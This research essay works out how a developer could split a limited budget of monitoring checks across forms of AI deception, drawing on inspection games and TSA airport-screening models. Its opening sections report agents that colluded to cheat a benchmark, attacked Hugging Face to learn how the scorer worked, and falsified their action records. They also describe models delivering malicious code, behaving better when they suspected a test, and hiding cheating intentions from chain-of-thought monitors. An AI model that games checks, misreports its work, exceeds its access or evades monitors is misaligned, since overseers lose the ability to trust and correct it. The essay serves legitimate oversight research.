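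Models may react more strongly to the suspicion that someone is testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer, and GPT-5.5 never did. Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often.

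The institute therefore cannot say whether the newer Claude models have better dispositions or are better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that adding alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind its own incident, which supports the explanation that dispositions improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why the newer models behaved better, but both explanations could be partly right.

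An earlier paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), isolates the effect of suspicion better by manipulating how much a model's reasoning dwelt on the possibility of a test. Covert misbehaviour fell when the model was more aware that it might be in a test and rose when it was less aware. The effect also depends on what the model suspects. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, yet it attacked in nearly a third of them. A model may attack if it thinks its victim is imaginary, but it tends to hold back if it thinks its own character is being tested.

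There is thus good evidence that models react to signs that they are being observed, although the size of the reaction varies widely and depends on the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) that the models they examined could not reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data. Such reactions are already a problem for a developer who wants to divide the budget according to past frequencies. If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, the frequencies from those tests will be too low, possibly by different amounts for different forms of deception.

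### Do they know which monitor is active?

A general suspicion of being watched could make a model more honest in every respect. The model can exploit a gap between monitors only if it has some idea of where the gap is.

The replays by Anthropic and the institute varied the evidence about the target and the audience for an answer, so they don't bear on what a model knows about particular monitors. The most relevant case is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had given its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and return a secret "flag" as proof. Some tasks were impossible by accident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages,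 and many worked together to cheat.

Within hours, the agents had found out how to produce a correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the flags would have been accepted.

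The agents therefore had a detailed but wrong belief about how OpenAI would check their work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mostly to find out how the scorer worked. The attacker in a security game is supposed to study the defence before choosing a target, and these agents did so. The case does not establish that agents can learn which checks are active. Their mistaken belief protected the test for a while, which is relevant to how much a developer should reveal about its monitors.

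### Do they choose a form of deception to suit?

The same incident offers the clearest example of displacement in AI agents. Submitting an illegitimate flag was the simplest way to cheat, but the agents expected the scorer to catch it. They instead worked on making their solutions look legitimate, partly by trying to tamper with the scorer or with the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Like the Ecuadorian firms, the agents adjusted whatever they thought the examiner couldn't verify.

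The comparison is limited because the agents wanted to pass a task, and the check they feared was a scorer, not a safety monitor. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and that the falsified entries were tests that anyone could easily notice. Most of the activity came from one unusually persistent internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The investigators also looked only at agents that had used the message board, so their figures are weak evidence of how often agents in general would respond this way. Finally, the agents thought the check was certain to happen, whereas a developer with a limited budget mostly has to rely on checking a sample, such as one transcript in five. It is unknown how the agents would have responded to that.

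A monitor can also miss misconduct when the model has made no strategic choice to avoid detection. When Anthropic ran new monitors on its earlier incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the victims as simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions or evade oversight, and no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

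The model's reasoning looked biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from the model's session one at a time and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It also gave contradictory answers when Anthropic pressed it, so at least some were not honest reports of what it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

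Training can cause similar displacement. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Training reinforced whatever the monitor failed to flag, so the model did not have to work out which monitor was active. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping monitors' verdicts out of training, but some pressure remains if it uses those verdicts to decide which models to release.

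None of these cases involves a model that switched from fabrication to omission because a developer was checking more often for fabrication. A developer could test for this by giving a model many similar tasks and telling it which monitor was running and how often, varying both at random from task to task. The developer would then run every monitor on every transcript, have people read a sample, and compare how often each form of deception occurred. The main difficulty would be keeping the model from recognising the experiment, since a model that suspects a test may stop deceiving altogether.

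Until there are good results of this kind, it is safer to plan for displacement, at least with capable agents. Switching forms takes a model almost no effort, and OpenAI's agents changed how they cheated to get past a check that existed only in a paper. The case for planning this way is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which often continued with its plan despite strong evidence that its targets were real. For such a model, how often each form has occurred in the past may be a better guide than a theory that assumes a perfectly calculating opponent.

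## How should the budget be divided?

If a model moves to whatever form of deception the developer checks least, the developer should judge a monitoring plan by the most harm that any one form does under it. In the running example, the developer would divide the budget of one check per transcript among the detectors so that this harm is as small as possible.

### Solving the running example

The expected harm from a form of deception is v × (1 − d × x), where v is the harm if it goes undetected, d is the detection rate and x is the coverage.

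With the fabrication monitor on every transcript, the model chooses omission, which does 6 units of harm against 2 for fabrication. If the developer moves a tenth of the checks to omission, the harm from a fabrication rises to 2.8, but the harm from an omission falls to 5.64, so the worst case improves. Moving more checks keeps improving the worst case until the two harms are equal. After that, fabrication does more harm than omission, and each further move makes the worst case worse. The best plan therefore equalises the expected harm of all the forms of deception it covers.

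If L is this common level of harm, setting v × (1 − d × x) equal to L and solving for the coverage gives the equal-loss rule:

x = (1 − L/v) / d

For fabrication, x = (1 − L/10)/0.8, or 1.25 − 0.125L. For omission, x = (1 − L/6)/0.6, or about 1.667 − 0.278L. The two coverages must add up to 1, so 2.917 − 0.403L = 1, which gives L = 4.76. At that value, coverage is 65.5% for fabrication and 34.5% for omission.

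Underperformance gets no coverage because it does only 4 units of harm even when undetected. The model can already expect to do 4.76 by fabricating or omitting, so it has no reason to switch. If the developer moved 5% of the checks to underperformance, L would rise to 4.88, and the added checks would only reduce a harm that the model wasn't going to choose.

The plan catches about 52% of fabrications but only 21% of omissions, because an undetected omission does less harm. A better monitor doesn't always need more coverage. If the omission monitor's detection rate rose from 60% to 80%, its coverage would fall slightly, to 31.3%, and the developer could move the saved checks to fabrication. L would fall to 4.5. Raising the fabrication monitor's detection rate from 80% to 100% instead would lower L slightly more, to 4.41. At this budget, a perfect underperformance monitor would change neither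 the allocation nor L.

To carry out the plan, the developer draws a random number for each transcript and runs the fabrication monitor 65.5% of the time and the omission monitor otherwise. A fixed schedule with the same proportions would be much weaker against a model that had worked out the schedule, since the model could omit information whenever the fabrication monitor was due.

### Comparison with simpler rules

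A developer might prefer a rule that needs no algebra. The table gives the expected harm from each form of deception under four such rules and under the equal-loss plan. The coverages are in the order fabrication, omission, underperformance.

| Plan | Coverage | Fabrication | Omission | Underperformance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check for fabrication | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
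| Equal shares | 33.3% each | 7.33 | 4.8 | 3.33 | 7.33 |
| Shares proportional to harm | 50%, 30%, 20% | 6 | 4.92 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Shares proportional to harm × detection rate | 58.8%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 5.29 | 5.05 | 3.71 | 5.29 |
| Equal loss | 65.5%, 34.5%, 0% | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4 | 4.76 |

Equal shares do worst, though they might seem the natural choice when you don't know what the model will do. They are worse than never checking for omission or underperformance. Shares proportional to harm have the same worst case as always checking for fabrication, but in their case it's because they leave too few checks for fabrication. Weighting by detection rate as well comes closest to the best plan, but it still uses almost 15% of the checks on a form of deception that needs none.

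If the model doesn't adapt, the equal-loss plan is worse than always checking for fabrication. With the earlier split of 60% fabrications, 30% omissions and 10% underperformance, the average deception does 4.68 units of harm under the equal-loss plan, compared with 3.4 if the developer always checks for fabrication. If the model adapts fully, the figures are 4.76 and 6. The equal-loss plan is therefore better on average when the chance of full adaptation is above about 51%. The evidence of displacement in AI models is indirect, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether a particular model is above that threshold. The case for the equal-loss plan is stronger if the developer also cares about avoiding the worst outcome.

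### What a larger budget buys

The developer should add checks for one form of deception at a time, starting with the form that does the most harm undetected. The first half-check per transcript should go entirely to fabrication, which lowers L from 10 to 6. At that point omission is as good an option for the model as fabrication, so the developer has to divide any further checks between the two. At about 1.31 checks per transcript, L reaches 4, and the developer should start checking for underperformance as well.

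With 1.5 checks per transcript, the same algebra applied to three forms gives coverages of 77.7% for fabrication, 61.5% for omission and 10.8% for underperformance, and L falls to 3.78. Some transcripts now get two checks, but it doesn't matter which monitors the developer pairs, because in this example each detects only its own form.

Extra checks become less useful as the budget grows. While only fabrication needs watching, each extra tenth of a check per transcript lowers L by 0.8. With two forms of deception to watch, it lowers L by about 0.25, and with three, by 0.11. The gains stop at 2.75 checks per transcript. The omission monitor then runs on every transcript but misses 40% of omissions, so the model can still cause an expected 2.4 units of harm, and only a better omission monitor would reduce this.

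### Inspection games

The equal-loss rule comes from inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they have an incentive to break. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish these games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody acts strategically. A developer who divides the budget by how often each type of deception has occurred before is in effect treating deception as a quality-control problem.

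Work on these games began with arms control in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considered problems such as a nuclear test ban under which inspectors can investigate only some of the suspicious seismic events. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) describes the resulting game, in which the inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods and the other side can count the visits.

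The smallest case has two days and one inspection. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 1 if a violation succeeds, and gets 0 if none occurs. Suppose the inspector uses the inspection on the first day with probability p. A first-day violation then gives the inspector an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Someone who waits can violate freely on the second day if the inspection has been used, and otherwise won't violate, so waiting gives the inspector an average of −p. The two averages are equal when p is 1/3. The inspector should therefore save the inspection for the second day two times out of three, because using it on the first day leaves the second uninspected.

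In most AI monitoring, unlike in this game, the model doesn't see the checks, so the developer can draw at random in the same way for each transcript. The game would better fit a weekly quota of human reviews, or a monitor that visibly blocks actions, if the model could tell how much of the quota remained.

Inspection games usually let the inspected side choose to obey the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport in Munich as an example. If inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, dodging the fare costs the same on average as paying it. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, that share is 5%. In theory the fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's rate of checking was close to the recommended one, but a newspaper reported in 1997 that the fines brought in only about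 half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that the checks weren't truly random, because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. The running example has no penalty for detected deception, so the model never does better by being honest, but with a penalty it sometimes would.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) solves a game with many sites and one violator. The running example is a special case of this game. The paper's formula for the inspector's effort at each site reduces to the equal-loss rule. The paper also works out the budget at which each new site first receives effort, and what happens when a site reaches its maximum coverage.

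Their game doesn't have to be zero-sum, so a larger budget can leave the developer worse off. Suppose that underperformance is still worth only 4 to the model but does 20 units of harm to the developer, perhaps because the model is underperforming on safety research. With one check per transcript, the model has no reason to underperform, and the average harm is 4.76. With 1.5 checks, fabrication and omission become no more attractive to the model than underperformance. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, about 20% of the model's deceptions are now underperformance, and the average harm rises to 6.8. A developer who can openly commit to a plan can avoid this by checking for underperformance slightly more often, so that the model prefers the other two forms. The average harm then stays close to 3.78. The example also shows that the developer's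 own estimate of harm can be a poor measure of what the model wants.

The rule also depends on whether effort means coverage or how thoroughly someone examines each transcript. In the running example, doubling coverage doubles the number of deceptions caught, but doubling thoroughness would not. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study prompted by the inspection of nuclear sites, considers an inspector with two sites. The inspector should spread effort over both sites in a fixed way if extra effort at a site has diminishing returns, but pick one site at random and concentrate on it if the returns are increasing.

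For example, suppose that a reviewer has one hour for two transcripts and would find 80% of the deceptions in a transcript by spending the whole hour on it. If the reviewer picks one transcript at random and spends the hour on it, they will find 40% of all the deceptions on average. Splitting the hour equally is better if they can find 50% of the deceptions in a transcript in half an hour, but worse if they can find only 30%.

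### The plan for any detection matrix

The equal-loss formula works when each monitor catches only one form of deception, but real monitors overlap. Many inspection models don't allow for specialised monitors either. *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) studies port inspections in which scanners and dogs can have different detection rates, but each has the same rate for every kind of contraband. A more general method is needed for a detection matrix, where each monitor's rate can vary with the form of deception.

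That method is linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity subject to constraints that are all simple weighted sums. Let D(m, f) be the rate at which monitor m detects form f, and let x(m) be the coverage of monitor m. The developer makes L as small as possible, subject to these constraints:

- for every form f, v(f) × (1 − Σ x(m) D(m, f)) ≤ L, where the sum runs over all monitors
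- the coverages x(m) add up to no more than 1
- no coverage is negative

The first constraint keeps the expected harm from every form of deception at or below L, so minimising L minimises the worst-case expected harm. Standard software solves such programs quickly. Here is a version of the running example in which the first two monitors overlap.

| | Fabrication | Omission | Underperformance | Best coverage |
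|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication monitor | 80% | 20% | 0% | 62% |
| Omission monitor | 30% | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| Underperformance monitor | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| Expected harm under the best plan | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 | |

The overlap lowers L from 4.76 to 3.96. Underperformance now needs a little coverage even though its monitor hasn't changed, because the other two forms have become less rewarding. A developer who improves some monitors should therefore recalculate the whole plan, including the coverage of forms that used to need none.

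A generalist monitor only adds another row to the matrix. The program assumes that at most one monitor runs on each transcript. If two run together, they may miss the same cases, so the developer can't simply add their detection rates and needs a separate row for each combination of monitors.

### The deceiver's side of the program

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the dual describes the model's best plan. Let y(f) be the share of the model's deceptions that take form f. The model chooses these shares to maximise the harm that remains after the developer has made the best possible reply:

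- the model maximises Σ v(f) y(f) − S, where the sum runs over all forms
- for every monitor m, Σ D(m, f) v(f) y(f) ≤ S
- the shares y(f) add up to 1, and none is negative

The first sum is the average harm with no monitoring. S is the most harm that any one monitor could prevent by running on every transcript.

In the original running example, the model's best mix is 31% fabrication and 69% omission. Without monitoring, these deceptions would do an average of 7.24 units of harm. Running the fabrication monitor on every transcript would prevent 0.31 × 10 × 0.8 = 2.48 units, and running the omission monitor on every transcript would prevent 0.69 × 6 × 0.6 ≈ 2.48. The two amounts are equal before the percentages are rounded, so 4.76 units remain however the developer divides the checks. No plan can guarantee a lower figure, which proves that the plan found earlier is the best one. S is also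 the rate at which L falls as the developer adds checks, about 0.25 for each tenth of a check.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' figures always match in a zero-sum game. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) credits George Dantzig's 1951 work with converting such a game into a pair of linear programs. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that von Neumann's theorem and the duality theorem of linear programming each imply the other.

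Anyone who learns from detected cases would get a misleading picture of the model's mix of deceptions. Under the equal-loss plan, the monitors would catch about 16 fabrications and 14 omissions in every 100 deceptions, even though omission was more than twice as common. Avenhaus mentions a result from arms control that inspectors should concentrate on the areas where violations are most profitable, and that violations will be concentrated there too. Only the advice about where to inspect holds here, because the model favours omission, where a check prevents less harm.

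The 31–69 mix is a benchmark and doesn't predict what the model will do. If the developer uses the equal-loss plan, the model does equally well by always fabricating, always omitting or combining the two in any proportion. The model's only reason to use the 31–69 mix is to stop the developer from gaining by changing plans.

### Security games and the difficulty of computing a plan

Researchers studying security games applied the same reasoning to much larger problems. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* that ten guards can protect 100 targets in about 17 trillion different ways. A program that assigns a probability to each of these is too large to solve. But the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard is there, so it is enough to choose the probability that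 each of the 100 targets is guarded.

Their fastest method, ORIGAMI, ranks the targets by how much an attacker would gain from each if it were unprotected. It adds targets to a list in that order, starting with the most attractive, and each time raises the coverage of those already on the list until the attacker is indifferent between them and the new one. It stops when the guards run out or when some target has a guard all the time. The running example followed the same steps as its budget grew. The method works even if the game isn't zero-sum, as long as a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

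Kiekintveld and colleagues also considered guards with different abilities, but left open how hard it is to find the best plan for them. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) settled the main cases in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*. In the table, "fast" means that the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "NP-hard" means that no method can be that fast on every instance unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

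| | Each guard covers one target | Each guard covers up to two | Each guard covers three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guards alike | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When each guard covers one target, linear programs give the probability that each guard should be at each target. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that the defender can achieve these probabilities by choosing at random, with suitable weights, among assignments that put each guard in one place.

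This can fail when guards cover pairs of targets. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can cover either of two pairs. If each guard picks a pair by tossing a coin, the coverage probabilities for each target add up to 1, so every target seems safe. But whichever pairs they pick, the two pairs share a target, so the guards can never protect more than three targets at once.

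Kim and colleagues propose spreading human reviewers over fields such as coding and medicine, which fits the easy case as long as each reviewer works in one field. Monitors are more like the guards in the hard cases, since one monitor may catch several forms of deception and different monitors catch different forms. But if only one monitor runs on each transcript, the linear program needs just one coverage value per monitor, however many forms each detects. The problem becomes hard only when a developer can combine many monitors on the same transcript.

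Even then, it should rarely matter at the scale of AI monitoring. If up to three of twelve monitors can run on a transcript, there are 298 possible teams, and a linear program with 298 coverages is small. Measuring how well each team detects each form of deception would take far more work than computing the plan.

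## How did airport planners handle many detectors and many methods of attack?

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) guards more than 400 airports with many kinds of check. Each works against some threats and misses others, and the agency doesn't have the staff to run them all. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked with the agency on two models of this problem. In both, the attacker chooses a method of attack as well as a place or a flight. The standard security game has only one kind of guard and one kind of attack, so these two models are closer to the problem of specialised monitors.

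### Attackers who plan around the checks

*GUARDS* (Pita, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that draws up random schedules for an airport's security staff. The staff choose among hundreds of activities, such as patrolling the perimeter or screening employees, in areas like ticket halls and cargo stores.

An attacker might use a suitcase bomb, a vehicle bomb, a gun or a chemical weapon, and it isn't practical for every airport to list every possibility. The program therefore generates attacks from the airport's security activities. For each area, it creates one attack for every set of activities that an attacker might avoid. Three activities give eight attacks, from one that avoids none of them to one that avoids all three. The attacker needs extra resources, such as time or equipment, to avoid each activity. Pita and colleagues call this a security circumvention game.

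The planners also considered a simpler model with one attack per area, which becomes less likely to succeed as more activities run there. The best plan in that model is to choose the most effective activities first, so an attacker can predict them. For example, if the staff always screen passengers and never luggage, a suitcase bomb gets through.

### Grouping identical activities

An airport may have ten trillion or more ways to choose which activities to run. Pita and colleagues reduce this number by grouping activities that protect the same area and are equally hard for the attacker to avoid. Activities in a group are interchangeable, so the defender loses nothing by choosing among them with equal probability. The program only has to calculate how many to run from each group. In the earlier example of ten guards and 100 targets, ten groups of ten interchangeable targets would reduce the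 17 trillion combinations to 92,378.

The paper illustrates this with four activities, two in each of two areas, and enough staff to run two. There are six possible pairs of activities, but only three ways to divide the staff between the areas. Each cell shows the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Activities run | Area 1, avoiding none | Area 1, avoiding one | Area 2, avoiding none | Area 2, avoiding one |
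|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in area 1 | 2, −1 | 4, −3 | −20, 10 | −17, 7 |
| One in each area | 2, −1 | −2, 0 | 5, −5 | −4.5, −0.5 |
| Both in area 2 | −10, 5 | −8, 3 | 5, −5 | 8, −8 |

The payoffs of −2 and 0 in the middle row are averages. The defender runs one of the two activities in area 1, chosen by a coin toss, and the attacker has planned around one of them. Half the time the attacker has avoided the right one and the defender gets −8. Otherwise the attack fails and the defender gets 4. (The paper prints −5 as the attacker's payoff in the last cell of that row, but the same calculation gives −0.5.)

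If the defender uses a fixed schedule and the attacker knows it, the defender can get at most −10, by running both activities in area 2. Running one activity in each area, chosen at random, raises this to −2. The best plan runs both activities in area 1 on 19% of days, one in each area on 67%, and both in area 2 on 14%. Under this plan, three of the four attacks give the attacker the same small loss, and the defender gets about 0.29 if the attacker picks the plain attack on area 1. The defender can make the attacker prefer that attack by changing the percentages slightly.

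The table leaves out attacks that avoid both activities in an area. If avoiding each activity still reduced the attacker's payoff by the same amount, such an attack on area 2 would give the attacker a payoff of 4 whatever the schedule. The defender's best possible payoff would then be −8, achieved by leaving area 1 open so often that the attacker prefers to attack there. Random schedules therefore help much less when an attacker can avoid every check at once with little loss of payoff.

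Grouping made the program much faster. With four areas, three activities in each and enough staff for five activities, the ungrouped version took 177 seconds and the grouped version took less than one. With more areas, the ungrouped version ran out of memory, while the grouped version solved a game with ten areas in about a second. The gain depends on having many interchangeable activities, so it would be small for a developer with a dozen monitors that all have different strengths.

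Pita and colleagues also tested the quality of the plans on 20 random games with ten areas, comparing the circumvention model with the simpler model and with spreading staff evenly. Only the circumvention model's plans gave the defender a positive reward. With enough staff for ten activities, they report a 200% improvement over either alternative. But the simulated attackers behaved exactly as the circumvention model assumes, so no other plan could have beaten it. The percentage is also hard to interpret when some rewards are negative, since a change from −1 to 1 would count as a 200% improvement.

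The program requires payoffs for every area, but security staff may not supply useful ones. If asked to rate a successful attack on a ten-point scale, they might answer −10 for themselves and 10 for the attacker in every area. Each airport instead answers factual questions, such as how many people an attack might kill, and a formula turns the answers into payoffs. An early version also cut off the decimals in displayed probabilities, and users who saw totals below 100% concluded that the program was leaving staff idle.

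### Adding detection rates

In the GUARDS example, an activity always stops an attacker who hasn't planned around it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) instead uses detection rates in its model of passenger screening, called a threat screening game.

The screener sorts passengers into categories, for example by flight and by how risky the agency considers them. Every passenger goes through a team, which is either one type of machine or a combination, such as a metal detector and an X-ray machine. Each type of machine can handle a limited number of passengers in a given period, and all the teams that include it share that limit. The attacker learns the odds, then chooses a time, a category to pose in and a method of attack. Some attackers may not have every choice, since the agency decides who counts as low-risk. The model therefore has several types of attacker,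 and the screener knows only how likely each type is.

Let E(t, a) be the probability that team t detects attack method a. Let N(c) be the number of passengers in category c, and n(c, t) the average number of them who go to team t. The probability of detecting an attacker who poses in category c and uses method a is

P(c, a) = Σ E(t, a) × n(c, t) / N(c)

where the sum runs over all teams. E is a detection matrix with a row for each team instead of each monitor, and n(c, t) / N(c) is that team's coverage of the category.

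Brown and colleagues assume a zero-sum game, which lets them solve each period separately. If a detected attack does no harm, as in their simulations, the best plan comes from a linear program much like the one for monitors. Let v(c) be the harm from an undetected attack in category c, z(k) the probability that the attacker is of type k, and L(k) the worst expected harm from that type. The screener makes Σ z(k) L(k) as small as possible, subject to these constraints:

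- for every category c open to type k and every method a, v(c) × (1 − P(c, a)) ≤ L(k)
- for every type of machine, the numbers n(c, t) for all teams that include it add up to no more than its capacity
- for every category, the numbers n(c, t) add up to N(c), and none is negative

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two flights have 100 passengers each. An undetected attack does 10 units of harm on the first flight and 5 on the second. All 200 passengers walk through a metal detector, but the body scanner can screen only 100 of them.

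| | Metal weapon | Plastic explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detector only | 80% | 20% |
| Metal detector and scanner | 90% | 70% |

With these rates, the attacker always does better with the explosive. If the screener scans half the passengers on each flight, the detection rate for explosives is 45%, and an attack on the first flight does 5.5 units of expected harm. The linear program applies the equal-loss rule to categories of passenger, assigning scans to about 87 passengers on the first flight and 13 on the second, so that the expected harm is 3.67 units on both.

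The model leaves out false alarms. It counts the place an innocent passenger takes up at a machine, but adds no penalty if the machine goes off. A developer would also have to count the time people spend checking false alarms.

### Average plans that no schedule can deliver

The linear program works with averages, which can include fractions of a passenger. In the exact solution to the example, the screener scans an average of 86⅔ passengers on the first flight. The screener can do this by scanning 87 passengers two times out of three and 86 the third time.

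Larger plans often work in the same way. *Get Me to My GATE On Time* (Schlenker, Brown and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three categories of nine passengers. The table shows the average number of passengers sent to each team, with one possible schedule in brackets.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 4.3 (4) | 1.5 (2) | 3.2 (3) |
| Category 2 | 0.7 (1) | 4.1 (4) | 4.2 (4) |
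| Category 3 | 3 (3) | 5.4 (5) | 0.6 (1) |
| Total | 8 (8) | 11 (11) | 8 (8) |

Because the totals are whole numbers, the screener can produce these averages by choosing at random among schedules like the one in brackets. This follows from a generalisation of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which gives the same result for guards who each cover one target.

Averages can fail when teams share machines. Suppose three categories have one passenger each, and three machines can each handle one passenger. Three thorough teams each use a different pair of machines. A passenger who doesn't go to a thorough team gets a basic check that finds nothing. The average plan sends each passenger to a different thorough team half the time. Each machine belongs to two teams, so it handles one passenger on average, and the plan meets every constraint in the linear program.

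But any two thorough teams share a machine, so only one can work at a time, and two of the three passengers always get the basic check. If a thorough team detects 80% of attacks, the linear program gives a detection rate of 40% in every category, but the best real schedule achieves only 27%. The same problem arises in Korzhyk and colleagues' example, where each guard covers a pair of targets.

Brown and colleagues prove that finding the best plan that a real schedule can deliver is NP-hard. Their method starts from the linear program's averages and adjusts the constraints. It relies on a 2013 theorem by Budish and colleagues about constraints that fall into two families. If any two constraints in the same family either don't overlap or fit one inside the other, every average plan can be delivered by some mixture of real schedules. The passenger categories form one such family, because nobody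 belongs to two categories. The machines' capacities often don't form another, because two machines can share a team while each also serves teams that the other doesn't.

The paper illustrates the repair with an example that has three categories of three passengers each and two machines with room for six passengers each. Team 1 uses only the first machine, team 3 uses only the second, and team 2 uses both. The average plan sends 3 passengers to team 1, 2.8 to team 2 and 3.2 to team 3.

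To remove the overlap, the method splits one machine's six places into fixed quotas for the teams that use it. Splitting the first machine into 3 and 3 leaves enough room for teams 1 and 2. The screener can then send three passengers to each team 80% of the time, and 3, 2 and 4 passengers to the three teams the other 20%, which gives the planned averages. Splitting the second machine would not work, because quotas of 3 and 3 are too small for team 3's average of 3.2 passengers, and quotas of 2 for team 2 and 4 for team 3 are too small for team 2's average of 2.8.

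When the method finds no split that is sure to preserve the plan, it keeps two sets of quotas, one rounded up and one rounded down, and solves the linear program again for the best mixture of them. The final plan can always be carried out as a real schedule. If the method never has to keep two sets, the final plan is also the best possible one.

### Results from simulated airports

Brown and colleagues tested this method on random games with five types of machine, ten teams and three methods of attack. The repaired plans did as well as the original averages, which no real schedule can beat, even in games where the method had to keep two sets of quotas. The method was also orders of magnitude faster than column generation, an older technique that builds a plan by adding one schedule at a time.

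They then compared three ways of sorting passengers: not at all, by risk level, and by both risk level and flight. Sorting by both gave the best results for every number of flights, as expected, since a plan that can treat flights differently can also treat them alike. In one game with five flights, the other two plans protected some flights well but left others exposed. The TSA (2015) added in workshop slides that sorting by flight has no benefit when all flights are identical, and that the benefit grows as flights become more different.

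Schlenker and colleagues drop the zero-sum assumption and prove that even finding the best averages then becomes NP-hard. The screener has to decide which attack to steer each type of attacker towards, and six types with ten possible attacks each give a million combinations. Their method, GATE, first considers small groups of types separately. It discards any attack that a type would not choose under any plan, then combines only the attacks that remain.

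The exact version of GATE did not finish any of the test games. A version that stops searching after 30 combinations without improvement was about ten times faster than a standard solver, which needed almost 10,000 seconds for 80 flights. The faster version solved games with 200 flights in about 40 minutes. Schlenker and colleagues reported a 5–10% loss of quality, though the loss grew as the games came closer to zero-sum. They generated all their test games artificially because they had no real screening data. The games are hard to solve mainly because they have many flights and types of attacker, so a developer with a dozen monitors and a few types of model to consider would have less difficulty.

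### What became of GUARDS and DARMS

In 2011, Pita and colleagues reported that they had delivered GUARDS to the TSA, which was testing it at an undisclosed airport and intended to use it nationwide if the test succeeded. In 2012, Tambe, Jain and colleagues described it as still under evaluation, while three related systems for police, air marshals and the coast guard were already in use.

The agency did schedule some security activities at random. Lum, Gill and colleagues, in *TSA's Comprehensive Strategy to Security at U.S. Airports*, reviewed its "Playbook", a collection of activities from which software selected at random. It is unclear whether that software was related to GUARDS. Staff could remove activities before the draw, add others afterwards, and choose which of the selected activities to run on a given day. Lum and colleagues point out that such changes can make the schedule less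 random, and that research had not established whether this strengthens or weakens deterrence. They also found that nobody had independently assessed whether the Playbook worked.

Brown and colleagues developed their model for the Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution (DARMS), the TSA's plan to match security to the risk of each flight. According to the agency's slides, DARMS would combine information about a flight's passengers, cargo, airports and equipment into a total risk. The agency might assign air marshals or rebook high-risk passengers if the total was too high, or relax some checks if it was low.

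The slides list the modelling of passenger screening as a completed proof of concept. They also say that DARMS still needed a way to measure how much each security measure reduces risk, alone and in combination with others. The threat screening game takes these numbers as given, as the detection rates E(t, a). The agency therefore had a method for computing the plan before it had the measurements the method required.

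McCarthy's *Hierarchical Planning in Security Games* (2018) discusses two further obstacles. The first is that threat screening games assume the screener knows in advance when passengers will arrive. The second is that the best plan may mix too many schedules for staff to become familiar with them all, which makes mistakes more likely. McCarthy proposes using only a few schedules, and measures how much protection this gives up. Software can switch between monitors without this problem, but the people who review the alarms may still have it.

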